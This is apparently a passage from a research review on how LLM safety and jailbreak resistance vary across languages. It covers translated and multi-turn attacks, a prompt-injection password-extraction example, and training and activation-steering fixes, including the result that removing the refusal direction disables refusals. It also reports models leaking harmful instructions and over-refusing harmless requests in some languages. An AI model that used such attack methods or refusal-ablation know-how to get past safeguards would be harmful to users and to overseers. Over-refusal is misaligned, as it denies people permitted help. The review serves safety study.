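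To test plain queries, the researchers machine-translated requests from MultiJail and kept the 47 that translated best. English had the lowest unsafe rate for every model, but the differences were small. Only DeepSeek-V3 exceeded 10% in any language, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Across all models, the differences in unsafe rates between languages were not statistically significant (p = 0.089). Language did affect the mix of refusals, harmful answers and off-target answers.

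Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translating a harmful request no longer works well as an attack. They contrast their low rates with the 83.5% that Deng and colleagues reported for ChatGPT in Swahili in 2023, but that figure is for requests with the role-play instruction. Without it the rate was 7.9%, so the comparison does not show that models have become safer.

The attacks came from a collection of 537 English conversations in which human testers had spread a harmful request over several messages and got a model to answer. Marx and Dunaiski again kept only those with good machine translations, which left 55, and sent each model the messages one at a time as a fixed script. On average, the attacks succeeded 72.7% of the time in English and 45.7% in Xhosa.

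English therefore went from the lowest unsafe rate on plain queries to the highest under attack. It was not the highest for every model. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave harmful answers in 52.7% of the English conversations and 60.0% of the Afrikaans ones. The plain queries and the attacks also contained different requests. Atil and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by using the same requests in both conditions.

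### Whether translation explains the gap

Marx and Dunaiski attribute the low attack success rates in Xhosa and Zulu to machine translation. They translated each prompt back into English and scored its similarity to the original in three ways. The scores correlated with attack success at 0.87 to 0.92.

The paper does not give the number of data points behind these correlations. Correlations that high are implausible for single conversations, which either succeed or fail, so the researchers probably compared averages for each language. The published averages for the four translated languages give similar correlations, from 0.87 to 0.94. With only four points, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation of 0.92 or stronger about 8% of the time.

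Even a firm correlation would have two possible explanations. Translation programs and chatbots both learn from the text available in a language, so the chatbots probably also perform poorly in languages that Google Translate handles badly.

In a second, better test, three native speakers of each language (only one for Swahili) corrected the first message of a conversation and sent it to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok. They then continued in their own words for up to ten messages, adapting to the model's replies, and recorded whether the model had produced something harmful. The translation score in the table is BLEU, which measures how much of the original wording remains after translation into the language and back (1 means all of it).

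| Language | Translation score | Fixed script, seven models | Live sessions, three models | Change (points) | Range among speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 | 79.5–93.8% |
| Afrikaans | 0.67 | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 | 86.7–91.0% |
| Swahili | 0.52 | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 | One speaker |
| Zulu | 0.50 | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 | 29.2–78.8% |
| Xhosa | 0.48 | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 | 36.7–74.1% |

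When native speakers replaced machine translation, attack success in Xhosa and Zulu fell slightly further behind English. The gap grew from 27 to 30 points for Xhosa and from 24 to 26 for Zulu. Attack success rose by 15 points in English, which needed no translation, so that gain must have come from something else, such as the freedom to respond to what the model said. Xhosa and Zulu gained less than English, so there is no sign that better wording helped them in particular. Afrikaans did catch up with English, but it had started only three points behind, with the best machine translations of the four languages.

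Marx and Dunaiski nevertheless take the gains in Xhosa and Zulu as confirmation that translation was the problem. They also report that human involvement raised the average success rate from 59.8% to 75.8%. The 59.8% is a simple average across the five languages, and the same average for the live sessions is 72.1%, not 75.8%.

The two columns of results are not strictly comparable. The live sessions left out Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant model, and dropping it from the fixed-script results would by itself raise the average by about three points in English and four in Xhosa. The speakers also judged their own conversations. Comparing languages within the live sessions is more reliable, because all the speakers tested the same three models.

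That comparison has its own weakness, because it used only three speakers per language. One Zulu speaker succeeded in 29% of conversations and another in 79%. Poor translation can hardly explain the spread, since all of them were native speakers. Some may have been more persistent or inventive, or more willing to call an answer harmful. Differences between languages therefore partly reflect differences between the few people who tested them.

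The paper's breakdown by model seems to cover one speaker per language, and its totals for Zulu and Xhosa match those of the most successful speakers. In that breakdown, GPT-4o gave harmful answers in ten of the Zulu speaker's eleven conversations and eight of the Xhosa speaker's nine. It could evidently follow such conversations and write harmful replies in both languages. The competence explanation can still account for lower averages, because an attacker needs more patience with a model that often misunderstands. But these results suggest that GPT-4o's limited Zulu gives little protection against a determined attacker.

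### Attacks chosen because they worked in English

All 537 source conversations had succeeded as attacks in English before anyone translated them. Selecting attacks this way can produce an apparent gap between languages where none exists.

Suppose that, of 100 attacks, 50 work in English, 50 work in Xhosa and 35 work in both. The model is equally unsafe in the two languages, but researchers who keep only the 50 attacks that worked in English will measure a success rate of 100% in English and 70% in Xhosa. Keeping only the 50 that worked in Xhosa would reverse the two rates.

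The effect in Marx and Dunaiski's test must be weaker than in this example, because their models differed from those the original testers had attacked. Only 72.7% of the English conversations worked again. Still, the English wording was chosen partly because it was persuasive, and translation could make it less so. The live sessions reduced English's advantage but did not remove it, since each began with a translated English message and the speakers had the first five English messages as a guide.

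In the live sessions, the Afrikaans conversations had a success rate 31 points higher than the Xhosa ones. Selection cannot easily explain this difference, because both sets came from the same collection. One likely reason is greater competence in Afrikaans. Another is that Afrikaans is closely related to English, so phrasing devised in English may carry over more easily.

A direct test would run in the other direction, with native speakers writing attacks in Xhosa and researchers translating the successful ones into English. The translated attacks should be less effective than the originals if their origin matters, and at least as effective if competence matters more.

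### The governments' joint test

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger exercise, in which AI safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The tests covered ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The work ran until February 2025, so the results describe an earlier generation of models. The models appear in the published results as A and B, with no indication of which is which.

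The full set contained 448 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime, along with 251 adversarial prompts. Native speakers checked the translations. A judge model labelled the answers, and human reviewers then examined them and made the final decision. Human review matters most for the adversarial prompts, where the judge's labels differed from the reviewers' more than in any other category in every language except English.

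Across all categories, 85.1% of model A's answers and 73.7% of model B's were acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. Most languages scored slightly below English, and all scored within about 10 to 15 points of it. Protection against adversarial prompts was the weakest category in every language where it was tested, and was especially weak outside English.

The Japanese team reports that attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, while attacks on the other succeeded 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. The models were 8 to 10 points less safe in French than in English. In Mandarin, attacks succeeded about a third of the time on both models, roughly nine points more than in English. The Korean team found 127 cases in which the English and Korean answers differed in substance. The attack worked only in Korean in 98 of them and only in English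 in 29. In Swahili, one model or both gave acceptable answers only about half the time.

These results go against the reversal. For private information, the French results even show the opposite pattern. Both models were 6 to 8 points safer in French than in English on those questions, but 8 to 10 points less safe under attack. Privacy results in English were generally poor, up to 14 points behind the best other language. When asked in English for a pupil's exam results, one model requested more details so that it could help, but it refused the same request in Telugu.

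The type of attack probably explains much of the disagreement with Atil and colleagues. Most of their adversarial prompts asked the model to compose harmful instructions. The joint exercise used prompt injection, in which one part of a prompt is meant to override another. A typical prompt contains a password, an instruction not to reveal it, and text meant to extract it. The attack succeeds if the model produces a single word, which takes very little skill in the language.

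Refusing may take more understanding, because the model has to work out which instruction takes priority. A confused model can give a secret away by accident. In one French test, the model declined to reveal the password but disclosed it anyway by saying that it was not "Delta012". Misunderstanding sometimes helped a model pass. Another French prompt told a model to avoid the subject of space travel and then asked it to decode a question about the moon landing. The model passed because it wrongly decoded the question as one about the world's largest country.

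The competence explanation therefore does not predict a reversal for prompt injection. The exercise is evidence against the idea that English is generally the less safe language under attack, but not against the explanation for Atil and colleagues' logic attack.

It also lends some support to the coverage explanation. Japanese has plenty of text online, so a 37-point gap in one of the models is better explained by training that teaches a model to resist injected instructions mainly in English than by a scarcity of text. Vij and colleagues call for more adversarial training in other languages, and mention that one of the two models officially supports only English. The results don't name the models, so readers can't tell whether that model did so badly in Japanese.

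The models often answered in English instead of the language of the prompt. One did so for 62% of the Japanese requests in one data set, and one for more than 75% of Telugu prompts. When the Canadian team asked in Telugu how to make a deepfake advertisement without the spokesperson's permission, both models replied in English, and one gave step-by-step instructions with a short section on ethics at the end. Both had refused the same request in English. *IndicSafeEval* found that telling a model to answer Punjabi prompts in English made attacks more successful, and a model that switches to English unprompted gives attackers the same advantage.

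There is less evidence on low-resource languages than the list of ten languages suggests. The testers did not use the adversarial prompts in Cantonese or Farsi, and apparently not in Telugu, which had the most striking results in Atil and colleagues' study. That leaves Swahili as the only language in the adversarial test that Atil and colleagues class as low-resource. Most languages had few reviewers, and in the Japanese work the reviewers could see the judge's label before choosing their own. The figure of 63.7% for Japanese is also higher than the main results imply, since in those results Vij and colleagues report around 50% acceptable answers for at least one model. The Japanese team ran some tests independently, which may explain the difference.

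### English and Spanish

Models have little trouble understanding Spanish, so testing them in it can show whether language affects their answers even when comprehension is good. *Same Model, Different Weakness*, by researchers at the data company Appen, compares US English with Mexican Spanish in Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni. Twenty-six experienced testers wrote 363 adversarial scenarios in English, each in a text-only version and a version with an image. Two native speakers translated them into Spanish, and a third checked the translations. Nine native speakers of each language rated the answers from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5, and any rating above 1 counted as a successful attack.

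Each cell of the table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, first in English and then in Spanish.

| Model | Text only | With image | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% / 12.3% | 10.9% / 10.5% | 11.3% / 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% / 10.5% | 18.6% / 12.0% | 18.1% / 11.2% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% / 33.3% | 45.5% / 30.7% | 50.5% / 32.0% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% / 36.4% | 31.9% / 34.8% | 31.2% / 35.6% |
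| Average | 28.8% / 23.1% | 26.7% / 22.0% | 27.8% / 22.6% |

Pixtral accounts for most of the drop in the average. Without it, the rates would be 20.2% in English and 19.4% in Spanish. Claude was equally resistant in both languages, while Qwen was less safe in Spanish and replaced Pixtral as the most vulnerable model there. A company choosing between Qwen and Pixtral on English results alone would pick Qwen, the worse one for its Spanish-speaking users.

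In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, attacks through wording succeeded less often in Spanish, and attacks with images also did on average. The abstract, however, states that attacks through wording weaken in Spanish while attacks through images grow stronger.

The claim rests on a narrower comparison of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). In English, the odds of success for prompts with a harmful image were about 1.4 times those for prompts that put the harmful text inside an image. In Spanish, the ratio was about 2.2. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives the reported odds ratio of 1.58. Harmful images were therefore more effective relative to text inside images in Spanish than in English, but both kinds of attack could still have been weaker in Spanish. The role-play result is also relative. In English, role-play prompts had 3.2 times the odds of success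 of prompts padded with distracting material, compared with only 1.5 times in Spanish.

Differences in competence probably explain little of this. In Atil and colleagues' study, GPT-4o was already almost as accurate in Spanish as in English, and GPT-5 is a later and stronger model. GPT-5 is therefore unlikely to have failed to understand or answer enough Spanish prompts to lower its rate from 18.1% to 11.2%. The GPT-5 study cannot rule this out, however, because it does not report refusals and off-target answers by language.

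The researchers offer a version of the coverage explanation, arguing that models learn safety from feedback on English text and so become sensitive to the rhetoric of English jailbreaks. But "sensitive" could mean either better at recognising these attacks or more easily swayed by them. If the training taught models to recognise the attacks in English, they should refuse more often in English, and the attacks should work better in Spanish. On average, the opposite happened. Commands to ignore instructions are a useful case because they tend to provoke refusals. If models recognised these commands mainly in English, the commands' success relative to the padded prompts should have been higher in Spanish than in English, but it was lower.

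The explanation fits the average only if sensitivity means being more easily swayed. Training in English may have made the models especially willing to adopt a role or accept a premise stated in English. In that case, the drop in Spanish should appear in any model trained mostly in English, but neither Claude nor Qwen shows one. This explanation is hard to examine further without knowing how the four companies trained their models.

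The English-origin explanation fits the pattern more simply. The testers wrote the role-plays and arguments in English, and the translators did not adapt them to Mexican culture. Such prompts may be less persuasive in Spanish even when every sentence is correct. The researchers reject this explanation because, they argue, a cultural mismatch would have weakened all attacks equally, whereas image attacks grew stronger. But image attacks grew stronger only relative to other attacks. An attack whose harmful content is in a picture depends less on wording, so translation should weaken it less, as the study found. This explanation does not account for Qwen's higher rate in Spanish.

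Differences between the English-speaking and Spanish-speaking raters may also have contributed. Each group judged only answers in its own language, so a slightly more lenient Spanish group would lower every Spanish rate. The researchers point out that leniency could not explain why Pixtral and Qwen changed order. It could still account for part of the five-point average difference, especially since a rating of "mildly harmful" was enough to count as a success.

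*Same Model, Different Weakness* shows that English was the less safe language for two of four models under attack. It did not test plain queries, so it cannot show that the attacks reversed the order of the two languages.

### What developers report by language

Developers can test their own models in many languages before release, and some of their results are public. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of requests that broke the company's rules, compared with 99.27% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all of the difference came from requests about illegal and controlled substances. Results varied little across seven languages.

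The seven languages were Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, none of which is low-resource by Deng and colleagues' classification. The small differences are good news for speakers of these languages, but they are not evidence about other languages.

They also concern single requests, not adversarial prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 both have sections on longer conversations and on prompt injection. The first covers languages other than English in a section on factual honesty, and the second covers them in tests of general ability. Neither has a section on how resistance to adversarial prompts differs between languages.

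Released products can rely on separate safeguards as well as the model's own refusals. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Anthropic gives Fable, the version for general use, extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. The company ran its standard tests of harmful requests on Mythos, which lacks those extra safeguards. Separate filters can also work less well in some languages. Talokar and colleagues found, for example, that OpenAI's moderation service was much less effective in Telugu than in English. Results by language would therefore be most useful if they covered both the complete product and the model alone.

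Results on plain queries are a limited guide to how a model will respond to attacks. Claude Sonnet 4 was almost equally safe on plain queries in all ten languages that Atil and colleagues tested, but its safety varied widely by language under the template attack.

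## What training experiments show about data and safety training

Companies rarely publish their safety training data, so tests of finished models give only indirect evidence of what safety training does. Researchers who train a model themselves can change the training, repeat the test and see in which languages the model becomes safer.

### Aya before and after safety training

Cohere For AI, the research arm of the company Cohere, released Aya, an open research model, in 2024. Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024, *Aya Model*) built it by training an older model with 13 billion parameters to follow instructions in 101 languages, about half of them low-resource. They made one version without safety training and a second, Aya Safe, with it.

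To produce the safety data, the researchers gave an early version of Aya 1,360 harmful requests in each language, each preceded by an instruction to be safe, and collected its answers. They then trained Aya Safe to give the same answers without the instruction. They tested both versions on 120 other requests from AdvBench. These are plain queries under this report's definitions, though the researchers call them adversarial prompts.

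Before safety training, human readers judged 89–90% of the answers harmful in English, Arabic and Hindi, the three languages they checked. GPT-4, which rated answers in more languages, classified about 82% as harmful in those three, 71% in Scottish Gaelic and 65% in Zulu. After safety training, it classified 1% as harmful in English and Chinese and 10% in Gaelic. The rate of harmful answers in Gaelic had gone from about 11 points below the English rate to 9 points above it.

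Üstün and colleagues attribute the low harmfulness figures for Gaelic and Zulu before safety training to Aya's weaker writing in those languages. When a model refuses very little, languages differ mainly in how well the model can use them, and it produces the most harmful output in the languages it knows best. Safety training reversed this order in Aya. An attack that cancelled the safety training could restore the original order, which would look like the reversal that Atil and colleagues reported. Differences in ability could therefore explain the part of that reversal that the coverage explanation leaves out.

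The size of the effect is also plausible. If an attack removed every refusal and changed nothing else, Aya Safe's rates would be 11 to 17 points lower in Gaelic and Zulu than in English. Under Atil and colleagues' logic attack, the gap between high- and low-resource languages on HarmBench was 15 points. The models and languages differ, so the match may be a coincidence.

However, Üstün and colleagues did not test either version under attack, so the last step is an inference. An attack may remove only some refusals, and more in one language than in another, or make the request harder to understand. One could test this directly by giving both versions the same disguised requests in English and Zulu. If the attack works by cancelling safety training, Aya Safe's rates should rise to about the same level as Aya's in each language.

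The comparison has smaller weaknesses. Aya already refused some requests, often describing itself as a model trained by Cohere. It had apparently learned these refusals from Cohere's Command model, which generated part of its training data. No human readers checked the Zulu or Gaelic answers, so GPT-4 may have missed more harm in them than in the English ones. Hindi also doesn't fit a simple ordering by resource level. Üstün and colleagues class it as high-resource, and Aya was as harmful in Hindi as in English before safety training, but afterwards Hindi had the highest rate of harmful answers (11% according to human readers). Every language had the same number of safety examples, so a shortage in Hindi didn't cause this.

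Tests by Neuwinger and colleagues show a similar change in Apertus-8B, a newer open Swiss model. They compared the model straight after pre-training with the finished version, which its developers had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. On translated HarmBench requests, the pre-trained version's unsafe rate was 15.6% in English and 14.2% on average over 60 languages. The finished version's rates were 5.5% and 10.3%. On a second set of requests, the English rate fell from 8.7% to 5.0%, while the average rose from 3.1% to 10.5%. The pre-trained version's averages are rough because it gave few answers that could be scored in some languages, but on both sets English was safer than the average only after the later training.

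### Does the obstacle lie in pre-training?

Aya Safe became much safer even in Gaelic. *The Language Barrier*, by Shen and colleagues, describes a less successful experiment from the same year. It reports compliance as the "harmful rate" and engagement as the "following rate". GPT-4's harmful rate was 0–2% in nine high-resource languages and 25–38% in nine low-resource ones. Its following rate was 98–100% in the high-resource languages and 65–82% in the low-resource ones.

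To find the cause, the researchers gave the pre-trained version of Llama 2 7B safety training in five high-resource and five low-resource languages, using translations of the same English data. One version learned by imitating good answers. Another then went through reinforcement learning, in which a separate reward model scores the answers and training favours those with high scores. They also tested Meta's own chat version. The last column of the table is the product of the two published averages, which gives an approximate unsafe rate. Each cell shows the high-resource figure, then the low-resource figure.

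| Version of Llama 2 7B | Harmful rate | Following rate | Approximate unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 77.4% / 80.4% | 33.0% / 24.8% | 26% / 20% |
| Imitation of good answers | 57.4% / 70.6% | 37.8% / 28.2% | 22% / 20% |
| Reinforcement learning | 66.0% / 78.0% | 33.8% / 23.6% | 22% / 18% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% / 57.0% | 90.8% / 36.8% | 32% / 21% |

The harmful rate started at nearly the same level in high- and low-resource languages. Imitation lowered it by 20 points in the high-resource languages and 10 in the low-resource ones, while reinforcement learning lowered it by 11 and 2 points. Part of the problem was the reward model, which picked the better of two answers 63% of the time in high-resource languages and 49% in low-resource ones, no better than chance. Training on a single low-resource language did not help even in that language.

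Shen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is pre-training. The safety data was balanced between languages, so they argue that the unequal gains must come from how little the model had learned of some languages beforehand. The 2026 review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* also names pre-training coverage as the main bottleneck, citing their study in support.

The paper's own experiment only weakly supports the idea that a lack of pre-training text limits safety training in low-resource languages. The researchers gave the same safety training to the ordinary Llama 2 and to a version with extra pre-training on multilingual text. The second version's rate of harmful responses was 2.4 percentage points lower in both low-resource and high-resource languages. If a lack of text had been a particular problem for the low-resource languages, they should have improved more. The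 extra text may have been too little to matter, or the machine-translated safety data may have been too poor in languages such as Kamba and Igbo.

The unsafe rate, in the last column of the table, is higher for high-resource languages in all four versions, unlike the harmful rate, because the model follows more of the requests in those languages. The gap is widest for Meta's chat version, whose training nearly tripled the following rate in high-resource languages. As in *TukaBench*, off-target answers affect the order even without an attack. The rates themselves are doubtful. Nguyen and colleagues found no harmful answers when they gave the chat version of Llama 2 7B 50 plain English requests from AdvBench, which is hard to reconcile with a harmful rate of 35.6% over five high-resource languages that include English.

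### Which languages developers cover

Developers publish little about safety training in languages other than English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) looked at 24 leading models with published reports. Twenty of the models supported a wide range of languages, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming. Some developers may have done such work without reporting it.

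Developers who report tests mostly test the languages they used in the later stages of training, which leaves out the languages where gaps in safety training are most likely. Meta's report on Llama 3, for example, gives red-teaming results for eight languages, six of them high-resource. Other developers have since adapted the model to Indonesian, which is not among the eight.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) say in *MPO* that the developers of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 treat Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili as outside the scope of their safety work. The exclusion of Chinese is surprising for Qwen2.5, because the paper also treats Chinese as one of that model's two main languages.

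Academic safety research also focuses mostly on English. Yong, Ermis and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications from the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops. Between 2020 and 2024, the yearly number of safety papers that studied only English rose from 6 to 118, while the number covering any other language rose from 1 to 35. Chinese came second, with about a tenth as many papers as English. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied. Jailbreak research had one of the largest imbalances, so researchers have probably developed most known attacks in English too, which is a premise of the English-origin explanation.

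Training a safe model on a new language can also make it less safe, even when the new data is harmless, according to experiments by Upadhayay and Behzadan described in the 2026 review. This makes it more plausible that adapting Llama 3 to Hindi to create Nanda weakened the model's refusals. *IndicSafeEval* found Nanda much less safe in Hindi than in Bengali or Punjabi.

### Carrying refusals over from English

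Several newer methods use a model's behaviour in English as the standard for its other languages. The method in *MPO* starts from a measure called the reward gap. For a harmful request *x*, a safe answer *s* and an unsafe answer *u*, the gap is

gap = (1/|s|) log p(s | x) − (1/|u|) log p(u | x)

where p is the probability the model gives to an answer and |s| and |u| are the lengths of the answers. A large gap means that the model strongly favours the safe answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap averaged 1.58 in English and 0.04 in Bengali, and the unsafe rates on the same 100 questions were 9% and 55%.

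Training then adjusts the model to bring the gap in each of the other languages close to the gap in English, while a second term in the objective keeps the model's internal processing of English almost unchanged. Training used only 100 requests, machine-translated into six languages. The table compares the result with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the same data. DPO is a standard method that trains a model to favour the safe answer in each pair. The requests are the plain queries of MultiJail. Off-target answers count as unsafe here, so the figures are not comparable with unsafe rates elsewhere.

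| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | After DPO | After *MPO*'s method |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6% | 6.4% | 2.2% |
| Chinese | 20.3% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Korean | 52.4% | 15.9% | 4.8% |
| Arabic | 16.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Bengali | 49.5% | 22.9% | 12.4% |
| Swahili | 37.8% | 37.1% | 10.8% |

DPO had almost no effect in Swahili, much as Shen and colleagues would have predicted. But the other method, tested on the same model with the same 100 requests, removed more than two-thirds of the Swahili failures. Pre-training therefore cannot have been the whole obstacle, because the model already knew enough Swahili to refuse more often.

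*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that uses no example answers. It runs two copies of the same model. The first copy sees a harmful request in, say, Bengali, together with its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. The second copy sees only the Bengali request and is trained to bring its word-by-word predictions closer to those of the first. In effect, the model learns to respond in Bengali as it would after thinking the request through in English.

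The researchers trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested in ten languages. Llama 3 8B's failure rate on MultiJail fell from 69.5% to 4.1% in Swahili and from 39.4% to 5.1% in Javanese, although neither language was in the training data. The model's average score on a multilingual knowledge exam hardly changed.

The method worked less well for Qwen3 8B in Swahili, where one version reduced the failure rate from 94.9% to 63.8%. Off-target answers, which this study also counts as failures, made up 57.1 of those 63.8 percentage points, and only 6.7% of answers were harmful. The model reasoned safely in English but then could not write a usable answer in Swahili. Here pre-training seems to limit the model's ability to write Swahili more than its willingness to refuse.

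*One Anchor for All* (2026) reports that training a small set of neurons shared between languages, using only English safety data, made vision-language models safer in other languages too.

These results provide little evidence about disguised requests. The requests in both of Qin and colleagues' test sets are plain, although the paper describes the sets as jailbreak benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues include one real attack, in which each request mixes words from several languages. Their method reduced the attack's success rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 18.1% to 1.6%. Because every prompt mixes languages, the result cannot show whether the model was safer in English or Swahili under attack.

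Better refusals of plain requests don't guarantee better resistance to jailbreaks. The 2026 review describes a study that trained open models in several languages on refusals written by OpenAI's o1-mini. Jailbreak success rose by up to 16.6 points, apparently because some ambiguous refusals confused the smaller models. Filtering out those refusals made the increase smaller.

### Training on disguised requests

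Neuwinger and colleagues trained models on both plain and disguised requests. Their data covers 44 languages and combines refusals of harmful requests with helpful answers to harmless ones that look similar. About 56,000 harmful requests are surrounded by jailbreak text, and about 22,000 harmless requests are disguised in the same way so that the models do not learn to refuse anything that looks like an attack. The researchers first trained the models on these examples, then used direct preference optimization (DPO) on the models' own answers.

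The table shows rates before and after all of this training. The test's harmful requests came from HarmBench, which the researchers had kept out of the training data. The plain requests were in 60 languages and the disguised ones in 58.

| Model | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, disguised | Refused, harmless but disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 31.8% → 0.2% | 5.3% → 8.5% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 24.6% → 0.3% | 8.7% → 11.6% |
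| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 24.6% → 0.5% | 8.2% → 10.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 22.3% → 1.0% | 10.0% → 21.3% |

The results for Apertus 1.5 before the extra training fit the coverage explanation. The model refused nearly all plain requests but gave harmful answers to a quarter of the disguised ones. After training that included disguised requests, almost none succeeded. Greater ability cannot be the reason, because the models mostly did worse on general tests afterwards. Llama's score on a set of mathematics problems, for example, fell from 84.0% to 68.5%. The models could also still follow disguised prompts, since they refused only 9–21% of the harmless ones.

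The test was easier because the models had trained on prompts of the same general kind, so the results may not extend to new kinds of attack. The training data did not include 16 of the 60 languages in the plain test, but the models became nearly as safe in those as in the other 44. This is further evidence that safety training can improve safety in languages missing from its examples.

The disguised test covers 58 languages but not English, so it cannot show whether English becomes less safe than other languages. The researchers' other test set, WildGuard, includes English, and they describe its prompts as adversarially framed. Before the extra training, Llama 3.1 8B's unsafe rate on HarmBench was 9.9% in English and 15.9% on average across all languages. On WildGuard, the rates were 10.7% and 10.5%. The gap for Olmo 3 7B was 20 percentage points on HarmBench and 13 on WildGuard, and for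 Apertus 8B it was about five on both. English was not clearly less safe than the average for any of the three models. The two sets contain different requests, so this comparison is rough.

The harmless requests also help explain why Llama 3.3 70B was less safe in English than in translation, an odd result mentioned in the introduction. Neuwinger and colleagues published the model's rates for each language on WildGuard and the share of harmless look-alike requests it refused.

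| Language | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.9% | 1.3% |
| Japanese | 14.1% | 2.2% |
| Yoruba | 9.9% | 0.5% |
| Spanish | 2.2% | 26.4% |
| Hungarian | 0.6% | 46.8% |
| Dutch | 1.2% | 50.2% |

Llama rarely gives unsafe answers in Dutch and Hungarian, but it also refuses about half of the harmless requests in those languages. In English it refuses almost no harmless requests and answers more of the harmful ones. The figures probably overstate the problem, since human raters agreed that a "harmless" request was harmless only 65% of the time, but that can hardly explain the 49-point gap between Dutch and English. Meta's list of supported languages does not explain the pattern either, because it includes Spanish but not Dutch or Hungarian. Llama's lower unsafe rate in Dutch and Hungarian comes at least partly from refusing too readily, which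 would look like better safety on a test with only harmful requests.

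## What measurements inside models show

When a model answers a harmful request in Swahili, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. The answer looks the same in both cases, but with open models, researchers can look for the difference in the model's internal activity.

### The harmfulness direction

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text so far into a list of numbers, several thousand long in the models discussed here. Researchers record this list at the end of many harmful prompts and average it, then do the same for harmless prompts. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the harmfulness direction:

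v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

score(x) = h(x) · v

Here μ is an average, h(x) is the list for a new prompt x, and the division gives v a length of 1. The score is the projection of the prompt's activity onto the direction. A higher score means the prompt lies further towards the harmful side.

Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers, averaging (4, 5) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful prompt then scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and the average harmless prompt scores 1.4. A new prompt with activity (2, 3) scores 3.6. If the model tends to refuse only above 4, it will answer this prompt, even though it scores well above the average harmless one.

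*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that removing this direction from chat models' activity largely disabled their refusals, and that adding it made them refuse harmless requests. But a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that safety refusals have different directions from refusals in which the model says it lacks an ability.

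### Lower scores in low-resource languages

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) used this method to study plain queries in 23 languages. It tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each language, machine-translated from English. On average, the models refused 87.9% of the harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. They refused only about 10% of the harmless requests in low-resource languages.

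The researchers calculated one harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in all 23. They then calculated the AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one (1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance). The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance in all of them, including some in which a model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful requests.

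Harmful prompts in low-resource languages nevertheless had lower scores on average. The AUC can stay high even when all the scores fall, because it depends only on their order. Fewer harmful prompts then score high enough for the model to refuse. When the researchers added the direction to Qwen's activity, refusals in low-resource languages rose, but the refusal rate there peaked at a larger addition than in high-resource languages.

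The refusal figures, unlike the AUC, depend on a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, which was instructed to count garbled and irrelevant answers as failures to refuse. Some of the drop from 87.9% to 43.9% may therefore reflect misunderstood requests. In a check of 600 answers in low-resource languages, GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels 92.5% of the time, and most of its errors were non-refusals that it counted as refusals.

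### A correction without retraining

If the signal is present but too low, it should be correctable without retraining the model. Aziz and colleagues built a small classifier that uses the model's activity to label prompts as harmful or harmless. They fitted it mostly on data from high-resource languages, then adjusted it to each low-resource language with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. When the classifier labels a prompt harmful, the method adds the harmfulness direction to the model's activity. Otherwise, it removes that direction.

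Refusal of harmful requests in low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, closing about half of the gap with high-resource languages. Refusal of harmless requests rose from 9.9% to 12.7%, and scores on a general-knowledge exam hardly changed. With the same data, AdaSteer, an existing method that also adjusts a model's activity, produced refusals to 52.8% of the harmless requests.

The averages for each model after the correction come from the published rates for the six low-resource languages.

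| Model | Harmful requests refused, high-resource | Harmful requests refused, low-resource, before → after | Harmless requests refused, low-resource, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% → 90.8% | 10.1% → 11.3% |
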